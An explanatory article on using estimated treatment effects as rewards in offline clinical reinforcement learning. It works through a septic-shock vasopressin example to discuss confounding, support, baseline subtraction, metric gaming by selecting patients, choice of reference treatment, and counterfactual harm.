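# Estimated treatment effects as rewards in clinical reinforcement learning

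## Background: learning treatment rules from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. A program searches for the decision rule that produces the highest total of a numerical score, called the reward. In medicine, the choices are treatments, and the program usually learns from a hospital's past records. The rule it learns depends heavily on how people define the reward. One proposal is to reward each treatment by its estimated effect, meaning how much better the patient is likely to do than under some cautious alternative. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of the two fields it draws on, reinforcement learning and causal inference, which is the study of how to work out from data what a treatment caused.

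### A patient whose treatment keeps coming up for review

A 58-year-old woman is in intensive care with septic shock. Sepsis is organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines septic shock by two signs that persist after adequate fluid. The patient needs vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to keep her mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above, and her blood lactate, which rises when tissues are under stress, exceeds 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) retains this definition and mortality figure.

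Her vasopressor is norepinephrine, the usual first choice. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the international guidelines, suggests adding a second drug, vasopressin, when a patient's norepinephrine dose keeps rising, but the recommendation itself doesn't specify a dose at which to add it. So every four hours her doctors reassess her and either add vasopressin or continue with norepinephrine alone.

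Reinforcement learning has a name for each part of this scene. The *state*, $s$, is the information in her record at the moment of decision. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, describe sepsis patients by 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, lactate and urine output. The *action*, $a$, is the treatment for the coming interval. Her doctors choose between two treatments. Tan and colleagues, who also work in four-hour steps, allow 25, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. A *reward*, $r$, follows each action and is a number meant to express how good the step was.

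Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it lies, so that the total the program tries to maximise is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor determines how much a death next week counts in today's treatment decision. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a decision very close to this patient's, in hourly steps over at most 120 hours, with a discount factor of 0.99. At that setting, a reward five days away keeps about 30% of its weight. At 0.90, which they also tried as a check, it keeps only a few millionths. The length of the step matters just as much. With four-hour steps over three days, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves the final reward with more than 80% of its weight.

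A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives a treatment for each state, or a probability for each treatment. "Add vasopressin once lactate passes 4" is a policy, and so is a neural network with 48 inputs. The *behaviour policy*, $b(a \mid s)$, is how clinicians chose treatments in the recorded data. Nobody wrote it down, and it combines many clinicians' habits. In the data that Kalimouttou and colleagues collected, clinicians at University of Pittsburgh hospitals started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.6 µg/kg/min, while those at the University of California, San Francisco, started it at about 0.14.

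To compare two treatments the program needs a forecast that reaches beyond the next four hours. The *Q-function* supplies it. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards if the patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and policy $\pi$ makes every choice after that. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the equation that ties each step to the one after it:

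$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state four hours later, $a'$ is the treatment that $\pi$ gives in that state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the patient's condition might develop. Given the Q-function of the best policy, the program could simply pick the treatment with the highest value in each state. Most of the work is in estimating that function, and any error in $r$ passes directly into the estimate.

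Researchers cannot let a program try doubtful treatments on patients in shock, so clinical systems mostly rely on *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of records. Riachi and colleagues describe its characteristic failure. The estimated Q-function tends to be too high for combinations of state and treatment that the records do not contain, so a program that picks the highest value tends to choose those combinations. A chess program can correct such an error by playing the bad move and losing, but an offline program gets no new data to correct its estimates.

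### Why the reward is hard to write

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for this kind of work because medicine, unlike games, has no built-in score. Survival is the obvious candidate for a reward. A common version gives +100 at the end of the stay if the patient lives, −100 if she dies, and zero at every earlier step.

The problem is that each patient then yields only one informative number, at the end. Death is common in septic shock (between 28% and 44% of the patients in Kalimouttou and colleagues' cohorts died in hospital), but one death may follow a hundred hourly decisions, with no indication of which of them mattered. The outcome is also a noisy measure of the quality of care because, as Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR*, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the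 best treatment.

Designers therefore add interim scores, which change every few hours. The most popular is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a worst possible total of 24. SOFA is a middling proxy for mortality, with an AUROC of 0.77 on large intensive-care databases, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. This means that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 77% of the time. A revised score, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025 and reached 0.79.

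A proxy can also move without the patient getting any better. In the SOFA table that Singer and colleagues print, norepinephrine at up to 0.1 µg/kg/min earns 3 points for the circulation, and anything above that earns 4. Vasopressin does not appear in the table at all. Suppose the doctors add vasopressin and this lets them cut the norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.08. The score falls by a point, and a reward built on SOFA registers an improvement, although the patient may depend on drugs as much as before. Kalimouttou and colleagues' reward combines in-hospital death with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose, so it would presumably count such a switch twice. (Needing less norepinephrine may be a real benefit. The score cannot distinguish the two cases.)

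Another failure bears more closely on treatment effects. Riachi and colleagues describe an earlier sepsis system whose reward penalised high SOFA scores and rises in them. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. In the records, hardly any of those patients had gone untreated. Most had received large amounts of fluids and vasopressors, and their rewards were still low because they were so ill. The penalty for severity would have done no harm if the records had included enough severely ill patients both with and without treatment, because it would have lowered both groups' rewards equally. With so few untreated severe cases, the program had to estimate their rewards from milder cases, which had better scores.

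Current rewards include survival alone, interim scores such as SOFA with lactate or the vital-signs score NEWS2, and weighted mixtures of the two. Work from 2026 uses language models for part of the design. Xu and colleagues have a model choose the relevant measurements and write the reward as code. Tan and colleagues have one grade each hospital stay from 1 to 5 based on the discharge summary, then fit a reward that ranks the stays in the same order. The grades seem reliable, since the model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But a patient who would have recovered fully on any reasonable treatment still gets a 5. All these rewards measure how the patient fared, which depends partly on the treatment and partly on her *prognosis*, the outcome expected from her condition before the treatment decision.

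### Effects, and the outcome nobody sees

Let $Y$ be an outcome for which higher is better, say 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 if she does not. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) uses the standard causal inference notation of *potential outcomes*, in which $Y(1)$ is the outcome she would have with the treatment, here vasopressin, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome she would have without it. Her own treatment effect is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Since her doctors can only choose one option, one of the two outcomes is always missing, and her own effect is never observed, however large the database.

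What data can sometimes deliver is an average. The *conditional average treatment effect* is the mean difference in outcome between the two treatments among patients with the same recorded features:

$$\tau(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = s\,\big]$$

The words "personalised" and "individual" tend to blur the distinction between a treatment's effect on one patient and its average effect on similar patients. If 60 of 100 patients with identical records would survive with vasopressin and 50 would survive without it, the conditional average effect is 0.10. The drug might save ten of them and harm nobody, but it might also save 30 and kill 20, or save 50 and kill 40. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. The "effect" that a system assigns to the woman in intensive care is therefore the average for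 patients whose records look like hers.

Whether records can yield even that average depends on two conditions. The first is that the treatment comparison is free of *confounding*, the distortion caused by factors that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In medicine this is mostly *confounding by indication*, in which sicker patients are more likely to be treated and also more likely to die. In the three outside datasets that Kalimouttou and colleagues used, clinicians started vasopressin at a median SOFA score of 9, whereas the median across all patients at the onset of shock was 6. A plain comparison of death rates would therefore tend to make the drug look worse than it is.

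Comparing patients with similar records removes only the part of the distortion that the records capture. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection, the microbe, or how soon a surgeon drained or removed the infected tissue, and they state that such factors could confound their results. A doctor who knows of an undrained abscess may well start vasopressin sooner, and the abscess also makes death more likely. Weisenthal notes that one cannot verify from the data alone that no such factor remains. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that the core problem of the whole acute-care literature is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures.

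The second condition is *support*, also known as positivity or overlap, which requires that clinicians gave each of the treatments being compared often enough to similar patients. The probability that a patient with given features receives a treatment is that treatment's *propensity*, and support fails where it is close to zero. If no doctor ever gave vasopressin to patients with falling lactate on a very low dose of norepinephrine, the records contain nothing about what it would do for them, and a model can only extrapolate. This is a common problem for learned policies, which can differ widely from clinicians' practice. Clinicians in the three outside datasets started vasopressin in 31% of patients, whereas the rule learned by Kalimouttou and colleagues would have started it in 87%. The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together, because recording more features to compare like with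 like leaves fewer patients who match on all of them but received different treatments.

### A reward made out of an effect

The *treatment-effect reward* is the estimated outcome under the chosen treatment minus the estimated outcome under a *reference*, the treatment or policy used for comparison. For the woman in shock, the reference might be norepinephrine alone. If patients like her have a 45% chance of survival with vasopressin and 40% without it, the reward for adding vasopressin is 0.05. For a much healthier patient, with chances of 91% and 90%, the reward is only 0.01, even though she is far more likely to live. The reward therefore no longer credits a treatment for the patient's good prognosis. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes its reward as an effect relative to a conservative reference. *Treatment Response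 Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) keeps a counterfactual reference but acknowledges that its adjustment does not remove bias from unmeasured confounders.

These rewards are difficult to estimate because each one compares two outcomes, only one of which was observed. Suppose the doctors added vasopressin at noon. The patient's record then shows how she fared with it, but an *outcome model*, fitted to predict outcomes from a patient's state and treatment, has to estimate how she would have fared on norepinephrine alone. The model's estimate is based on other patients, whose doctors saw no need for a second drug. If those patients were less ill in ways the record omits, the model predicts too good an outcome for her on norepinephrine alone. The estimated difference is then too small, and the program learns that vasopressin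 helps less than it does. Had the doctors left her on norepinephrine alone, the model would have had to estimate her outcome with vasopressin instead.

Confounding is a problem for offline learning with any reward. If the reward is based on survival or lactate, it is a measurement, and the bias enters later, when the program infers from the measurements which treatment to prefer. An estimated treatment effect is already biased when the program starts using it as a reward, and further training on the same records will not reveal the bias.

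## Writing the reward as a treatment effect

A treatment-effect reward compares an outcome under the chosen treatment with an outcome under either the reference treatment or the care that such patients usually get. Designers can read the chosen treatment's outcome from the record or predict it with a model. These choices lead to three formulas with different data requirements.

### Three formulas for one patient

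Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, $a$ the chosen treatment, $a_0$ the reference treatment, and $\hat\mu(s,a)$ the outcome model's prediction for a patient in state $s$ who receives $a$. The *observed-minus-reference* reward is

$$r = Y - \hat\mu(s,a_0)$$

It needs a model for the reference treatment only, fitted to patients who received it. That prediction needs support and an absence of confounding.

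The *predicted-effect* reward replaces the recorded outcome with a second prediction:

$$r = \hat\mu(s,a) - \hat\mu(s,a_0)$$

Qin and colleagues' reward has this form, with their outcome model predicting an immediate outcome from the state and the action. The formula needs sound predictions for every treatment the policy might choose. It will also produce a number for a treatment that no doctor ever gave to such a patient, and that number looks like any other. (Doubly robust scores, which use propensities to correct the model with recorded outcomes, reduce the dependence on the model.)

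The *prognosis-adjusted* reward drops the reference altogether:

$$r = Y - \hat m(s)$$

Here $\hat m(s)$ predicts the outcome from the patient's features before treatment, under whatever mix of treatments clinicians gave. Developers can check this prediction on held-out patients because every record contains the observed outcome, whereas no record shows how a patient would have done if she had received the reference instead. The drawback is that a reward of zero now means the patient did as well as such patients usually do, and usual care varies between hospitals. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, uses a reward of this form for stroke patients and calls it a diagnostic, not an estimate of a causal effect.

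Take the woman in septic shock again, with a 45% chance of survival if she gets vasopressin and 40% on norepinephrine alone. Suppose that doctors give vasopressin to 30% of patients like her. Her prognosis under usual care is then $0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 0.415$. With $Y = 1$ for survival and $Y = 0$ for death, the rewards are:

| Reward | Vasopressin, she lives | Vasopressin, she dies | Average on vasopressin | Average on norepinephrine alone | Difference |
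|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-minus-reference | +0.600 | −0.400 | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Predicted-effect | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Prognosis-adjusted | +0.585 | −0.415 | +0.035 | −0.015 | 0.050 |

The three rewards differ widely for a single patient, but averaged over many patients like her, each is 0.05 higher for vasopressin than for the alternative. The average prognosis-adjusted reward for vasopressin is only 0.035, because it is measured against usual care, which already includes some vasopressin. A designer who reads that average as the drug's effect will therefore understate it.

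### What subtraction cannot change

The agreement in the last column is no accident. Call the subtracted quantity the baseline and write it $g(s)$, to stress that it may depend on the patient but not on the treatment. For a single decision,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) - g(S) \mid S=s\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid S=s\,] - g(s)$$

$$\text{so}\quad \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) - g(S) \mid S=s\,] = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid S=s\,]$$

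Subtracting $g$ shifts every treatment's expected outcome by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The proof doesn't require $g$ to be a good prediction, so even subtracting the patient's age in years would leave the best treatment the same.

*Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this for two-arm randomised trials. The method weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment she received. A trial's designers set these probabilities, but in hospital records they must be estimated. If the estimates are wrong, the subtracted baseline no longer cancels exactly in a method weighted this way, and the choice of baseline can change the learned rule. The result also covers only a single decision. When a treatment changes the patient's next state, it also changes the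 baseline subtracted from the next reward.

Subtracting each patient's prognosis from the outcome doesn't change which treatment is best, but it reduces variance, which is useful mainly because samples are small. If half the patients have a 40% chance of survival and half have a 90% chance, whatever the treatment, the variance of the raw outcome is 0.2275, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the two groups. Subtracting the prognosis removes this part, about 27% of the total, and leaves the chance variation in who lives and who dies. The predicted-effect reward removes the chance variation too, since it uses no individual outcome, but then the learning program can learn no more about the treatment's effect than the outcome model already contains.

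Subtraction also makes patients comparable. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial in which the expected outcome is $3X + XA$, where $X$ is a patient feature and $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the treatment. A patient with $X = 1$ can expect 4 on the better treatment and 2 on the worse one, while a patient with $X = 0.25$ can expect 1 and 0.5. In raw outcomes, the first patient does twice as well on the worse treatment as the second does on the better one. Subtracting $3X$ gives −1 for the patient on the worse treatment and +0.25 for the patient on the better one.

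A third gain is that the reward has a meaningful zero. An older method, outcome weighted learning, gives more weight to recommending the treatment a patient received if she did better. It requires outcomes that are never negative, so even a patient who did badly counts in favour of her treatment, and with a flexible model the learned rule tends to copy the assignments in the data, which are random in a randomised trial. Zhou and colleagues subtract a baseline from the outcome, so a patient who did worse than expected counts against the treatment she received.

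Their baseline is the average of the expected outcomes under the two treatments, which for the woman in shock would be 0.425. *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) subtracts the expected outcome for patients like her if each had received the other treatment, which is 0.435. Vasopressin comes out ahead by 0.05 with either baseline, as it does with the reference outcome (0.40) and the usual-care prognosis (0.415), but the choice of baseline affects how noisy the estimate is when there are few patients.

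None of this removes confounding. Suppose the true chances are still 45% and 40%, but doctors give vasopressin to patients who are sicker in ways the record omits. Among patients with her record, 38% of those given the drug survived, compared with 43% of those not given it. These figures are consistent with a drug that raises everyone's chance of survival by five points: the treated patients would have had a 33% chance without it, and the untreated ones a 48% chance with it. Yet every formula now makes the drug look five points worse than norepinephrine alone. The observed-minus-reference reward averages −0.05 on vasopressin and zero on norepinephrine alone, the predicted-effect reward is −0.05, and the prognosis-adjusted reward averages −0.035 on vasopressin and +0.015 without it.

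The usual-care prognosis in this example is still 41.5%. The prognostic model would pass any calibration test, yet the reward built on it would still favour the wrong treatment. Subtracting a prognosis removes recorded severity from the reward, but confounding by indication remains through unrecorded severity. Only better measurement, a randomised comparison or another sound causal design can address this confounding.

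### When the agent chooses whom to treat

The cancellation above holds only if the total includes every patient, treated or not. If the score covers only treated patients, whoever makes the decisions can raise it by choosing which patients to treat.

In December 1990 New York began to publish each hospital's death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with figures for hospitals and individual surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly Medicare patients in those two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After publication began, the chance that a heart attack patient had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, defined as those with no hospital stay in the year before the heart attack.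 Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant rise among sicker patients under only one of the two start dates that Dranove and colleagues tried.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had the operation, one-year mortality seemed to have fallen by about a percentage point. They attribute the fall to a healthier mix of surgical patients, whereas earlier studies had taken similar figures as proof that surgery had improved.

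These report cards already adjusted for risk by comparing deaths with the number expected from the patients' recorded condition, much as a prognosis-adjusted reward does. But surgeons know things about a patient that the database doesn't record, and can favour people who are healthier than their records suggest. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) find modest improvements in some outcomes, but list risk-averse decisions and the avoidance of high-risk cases among the unintended effects that may accompany them.

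The 2002 study has weaknesses. When the two states were allowed separate time trends, the changes in treatment largely vanished but the worse outcomes remained, which makes it harder to say exactly how the harm came about. The study also covers at most the first four years, before surgeons had much time to improve or leave the field. Still, it is hard to explain a better score among the treated alongside worse health among everyone at risk without selection.

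Wang, Bates, Aronow and Jordan (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, turn this into a model. A regulator announces a reward, and a provider then treats whichever patients maximise it. The provider's *best response* is the resulting policy, and its *regret* is the welfare that patients lose compared with the best possible policy. Write $\pi(X) = 1$ if the provider treats a patient with features $X$ and 0 otherwise. The three rewards are then

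$$\text{average treated outcome:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) \mid \pi(X)=1\,]$$

$$\text{average effect on the treated:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1)-Y(0) \mid \pi(X)=1\,]$$

$$\text{total effect:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(X)\,(Y(1)-Y(0))\,]$$

In an invented example, patients fall into four groups of equal size. Treatment lowers survival from 96% to 95% in mild cases, but raises it from 80% to 86% in moderate cases, from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 10% to 14% in very severe cases. The best policy treats everyone except the mild cases, which raises survival across all patients by 7.5 percentage points compared with treating no one.

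| Reward | Best response | Groups treated | Change in overall survival (points) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | Treat only those who do best under treatment | Mild | −0.25 | 7.75 |
| Average effect on the treated | Treat only those who gain most | Severe | +5.00 | 2.50 |
| Total effect | Treat everyone who gains | Moderate, severe, very severe | +7.50 | 0 |

Rewarding the average treated outcome leads the provider to treat the one group that treatment harms. Subtracting the untreated outcome fixes this, but the provider then turns away moderate cases, because treating them would lower the average effect from 20 points to 13 even though it would save lives. Only rewarding the total effect results in no regret. Dividing the total by the number of all patients would be harmless because the provider can't change that number, but the provider can change the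 number of treated patients.

Returns in offline reinforcement learning normally cover every patient in the data, which avoids the problem. The problem recurs if someone scores a system by its average effect per alert, or trains it only on patients who received active treatment. A sepsis alarm judged on the average benefit per alarm would score highest if it sounded only for the single patient most certain to benefit.

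### A policy that sees more than the reference model

The total effect has zero regret when the regulator can predict the untreated outcome from everything the provider knows. Surgeons' private knowledge breaks that assumption, but Wang and colleagues prove that regret is still at most $2\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ measures how much the expected untreated outcome varies with features that only the provider sees, among patients with identical inputs to the reward model. The peer-reviewed version, *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare* (2024), links this information gap to unobserved heterogeneity in causal inference.

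Suppose that the predicted untreated outcome is off by at most $\gamma$ for every patient, given everything the provider knows. Then every policy's score is within $\gamma$ of its true total effect. The best policy may score up to $\gamma$ too low, and the policy the provider prefers may score up to $\gamma$ too high. The preferred policy can therefore score higher even if its true total effect is worse by as much as $2\gamma$, but no more.

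In clinical reinforcement learning, a learned policy takes the place of the provider, and a reference model takes the place of the regulator's formula. Suppose the policy's inputs include a measure of frailty that the reference model lacks. Two groups of equal size have identical records except for frailty. Robust patients have a 60% chance of survival without treatment and 58% with it. Frail patients have a 40% chance without treatment and 48% with it. The reference model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it predicts a 50% chance of survival without treatment for everyone.

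The choice of reward for patients who received the reference treatment matters a great deal. A simple option is to give them exactly zero, because the reference has no effect relative to itself. Wang and colleagues' total-effect reward is defined so that untreated patients score zero. The alternative is to apply the observed-minus-reference formula to these patients too, so that each one's reward is their own outcome minus the prediction.

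| Patient | Average reward if treated | If untreated, with reward set to zero | If untreated, with own outcome minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | +0.08 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Frail | −0.02 | 0 | −0.10 |

With the zeros, the program learns to treat the robust patients, whom treatment harms, and not the frail ones, whom it would help. It reproduces the surgeons' selection of healthy patients without having any strategy. With the patients' own outcomes, it makes the right decision for both groups even though the reference model is just as wrong, because the same faulty 0.50 is subtracted from both options and cancels out.

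With the predicted-effect reward, the result depends on which outcome models include the frailty measure. If a single model without it supplies both predictions, they average 53% for treated patients and 50% for untreated ones, so treating any patient earns a reward of +0.03. The policy then treats both groups and gains nothing from seeing frailty, but there is no reversal. The reversal returns if the designer adds the frailty measure to the model for the active treatment but not to the reference model.

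The simple remedy seems to be to give the reference model every feature that the policy sees. Adding only some of them is less reliable, because Wang and colleagues' theorem only puts an upper bound on the loss, which can increase or decrease within that bound as the features change. A richer reference model can make matters worse if it removes one of two errors that used to offset each other. Suppose a model ignores both age and kidney function, and a group of patients is old but has unusually good kidneys. The two omissions may roughly cancel. If we add only age, the model underestimates how well these patients would do on the reference, so treating them looks better than it is.

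The comparison with a strategic provider is loose. A surgeon can refuse a patient, while a policy for septic shock has to choose something for everyone in the unit. A regulator cannot see what the surgeon sees, but the designer of a learning system chooses the inputs to both models and can give them the same information. Matching the lists of inputs is not quite enough if the reference model gets only a summary of them, because a network that reads hourly measurements may detect frailty from their pattern even when it is not an input feature. A best response also assumes that the provider knows how patients will fare, whereas a program has to estimate this from the records, and $\gamma$ does not account for the errors in those estimates.

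## Choosing the treatment to compare against

The choice of reference treatment matters because real records are limited and cautious programs penalise uncertain or harmful treatments. The reference then determines what the program defaults to when there is little evidence, and sometimes which of two equally effective treatments it prefers. With unlimited data and a program that ignored uncertainty, any reference would work for a single decision, because subtracting it doesn't change which treatment ranks highest.

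### Five candidates

| Reference | Question the effect answers | Is it well defined? | Did similar patients receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment or placebo | Does the drug work at all? | Yes for one drug, less so for a whole regimen | Rarely among the sickest; placebo only in trials |
| Lowest dose | What does a higher dose add? | Only if the designer names a dose, since a "lowest" band may include zero | Mostly milder cases |
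| Guideline care | Is this better than the recommendation? | Only where the guideline says what to give and when | Usually many, except patients with a reason to deviate |
| What her clinicians would have done | Should the program overrule them? | Depends on whether it means this doctor, this hospital or all hospitals | Yes, as long as the reference follows the recorded mix of treatments |
| Her previous treatment | Is it time for a change? | Yes, after the first decision | Often if stable, less often if getting worse |

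For the woman in septic shock, norepinephrine alone fits several of these comparators. It is her previous treatment, the "no vasopressin" option, and arguably guideline care, until her dose has been rising for a while and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests adding vasopressin. From then on, adding vasopressin is guideline care, so its effect relative to guideline care is zero. The recommendation doesn't give the norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin, so two designers who both name "guideline care" as their comparator could score the same treatment differently.

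Giving no vasopressor would be a poor reference for a patient in septic shock, because such patients need vasopressors by definition and hardly any comparable patients went without them. Her previous treatment is easy to look up, but it changes whenever the program changes the dose. If the program raises the dose at noon, it measures the effect of the four o'clock dose relative to that higher dose, so a steep increase can look like a series of small ones.

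"What a patient's clinicians would have done" can mean what doctors do on average for patients with similar records, which a model can estimate. It can also mean what her own doctor intends to do today, which may reflect information missing from her record. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, show how to learn about the doctor's intention by combining a randomised trial with ordinary records.

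Take the confounded example from earlier, in which 30% of patients like her get vasopressin and 38% of those survive, compared with 43% of the rest. Suppose a trial in the same kind of patient finds 45% survival with the drug and 40% without. The trial's 45% averages over patients whose doctors would have given the drug anyway and patients whose doctors would have withheld it. The records already give the survival of the former on the drug (38%), so we can solve for the latter:

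$$\frac{0.45 - 0.30 \times 0.38}{0.70} = 0.48$$

The same step gives 33% survival without the drug for patients whose doctors would have given it, so vasopressin raises survival by five percentage points in both groups. If 49% of the untreated patients in the records had survived instead of 43%, the drug would raise survival by 19 points among patients whose doctors would have given it and lower it by one point among the rest. Because the effect can depend on what the doctor would have chosen, a program should get the doctor's opinion before overruling it.

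The calculation requires that the trial and the records draw on the same population and that doctors in routine care give the treatment they intend. It also covers only two treatments.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Qin and colleagues describe their reference treatment as conservative, a word that can mean either the least intervention (no drug, or the lowest dose) or the safest choice when little is known. These are probably the same for a mild rash, but in septic shock, withholding a vasopressor is the least intervention and may well be the most dangerous option.

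Suppose a vasopressor is estimated to raise survival by 4 percentage points compared with no vasopressor, with an interval from −2 to +10. A cautious program scores each treatment by the lower end of its interval. The reference, here no vasopressor, has an effect of exactly zero compared with itself, so the program chooses an alternative only if the lower end of that alternative's interval is above zero.

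| Reference | Alternative | Estimated effect (points) | Interval | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Give it | +4 | −2 to +10 | Withhold |
| Usual care, which is to give it | Withhold it | −4 | −10 to +2 | Give |

The patient gets opposite treatments in the two rows, even though the data and the program are the same. In general, suppose the interval for the effect of giving the drug rather than withholding it runs from $L$ to $U$. The program gives the drug only when $L > 0$ under the first reference, and unless $U < 0$ under the second. The choice of reference therefore determines the treatment whenever the interval includes zero, and makes no difference otherwise. Hidden confounding would widen the interval further.

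If we treat the interval as a 95% interval from a normal distribution and assume no prior opinion about the drug, the drug has about a 90% chance of helping. The program still withholds it when the reference is no treatment. That could be right for an expensive add-on with poorly known side effects in a patient who is stable without it, but it is hard to defend when it would leave a patient in untreated shock.

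Medical ethics provides some support for using usual care as the comparison. Sarvet and Stensrud cite the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who use a "standard of due care" to judge whether a doctor has wrongly imposed a risk. But several standards can exist at once, for instance when trials have found a new treatment no worse than the old one. Usual care can also be bad, and a program that departs from it only on strong evidence will repeat its mistakes when that evidence is lacking.

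### When few patients received the reference

Suppose that among 1,000 of the sickest patients in a database, only 20 (2%) received the reference treatment, no vasopressor. An estimate of how all 1,000 would have fared without the drug has to count each of those 20 as 50 patients. If eight of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. One more death would lower the estimate to 35%, a bigger change than the four-point effect in the example above. If half of 1,000 milder patients went without the drug, the margin would be about four points.

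The 20 patients are unlikely to be typical either. Some may have declined further treatment, and others may have died before they could start the drug. Weighting them by 50 also multiplies the influence of whatever is unusual about them.

An outcome model will usually estimate a smaller margin because it relies partly on data from patients who are less ill. If survival without a vasopressor drops sharply only in severe shock, the model can fail to capture the drop and underestimate the drug's benefit for the patients who need it most. Much the same happened with the sepsis policy that Riachi and colleagues described.

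When a dataset lacks untreated patients, they can sometimes be taken from a trial or from other records, as *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* suggests. The outside source must cover every kind of patient the program will score, and untreated patients with the same features must fare equally well in both settings. An old placebo arm may fail the second condition if the rest of intensive care has improved since.

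Switching the reference to usual care changes which treatment the program falls back on when the comparison between giving and withholding treatment is too imprecise to use. Among the sickest patients, this would be the treatment that 98% of them received. The comparison itself still relies on the same 20 people.

### Harm to an individual

The comparisons so far use the reference treatment's average outcome in the reward. Some researchers want to compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that same patient under the reference treatment. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both result in 80% survival, so their average effects are the same, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have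 lived without it.

Write $U(a)$ for how well a patient would do under treatment $a$, and $\bar a$ for a chosen *default action*. Expected counterfactual harm is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\}\big]$$

Expected benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary average effect. Richens and colleagues choose the treatment with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \lambda h(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets.

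This penalty breaks the cancellation that made the reference harmless. Here are the two treatments with $\lambda = 1$:

| Treatment | Survival | Harm, default no treatment | Score | Harm, default treatment 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |

The 0.16 assumes that whether treatment 2 kills a patient is unrelated to how she would do on treatment 1. Even with perfect knowledge, the preferred treatment depends on the default used for comparison. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to the practitioner. They find that a doctor who ignores a guideline and leaves a patient untreated causes harm, because they compare this with the guideline treatment, but that a passer-by who does nothing causes none, because they compare this with doing nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of wellbeing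 instead of a default action, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default.

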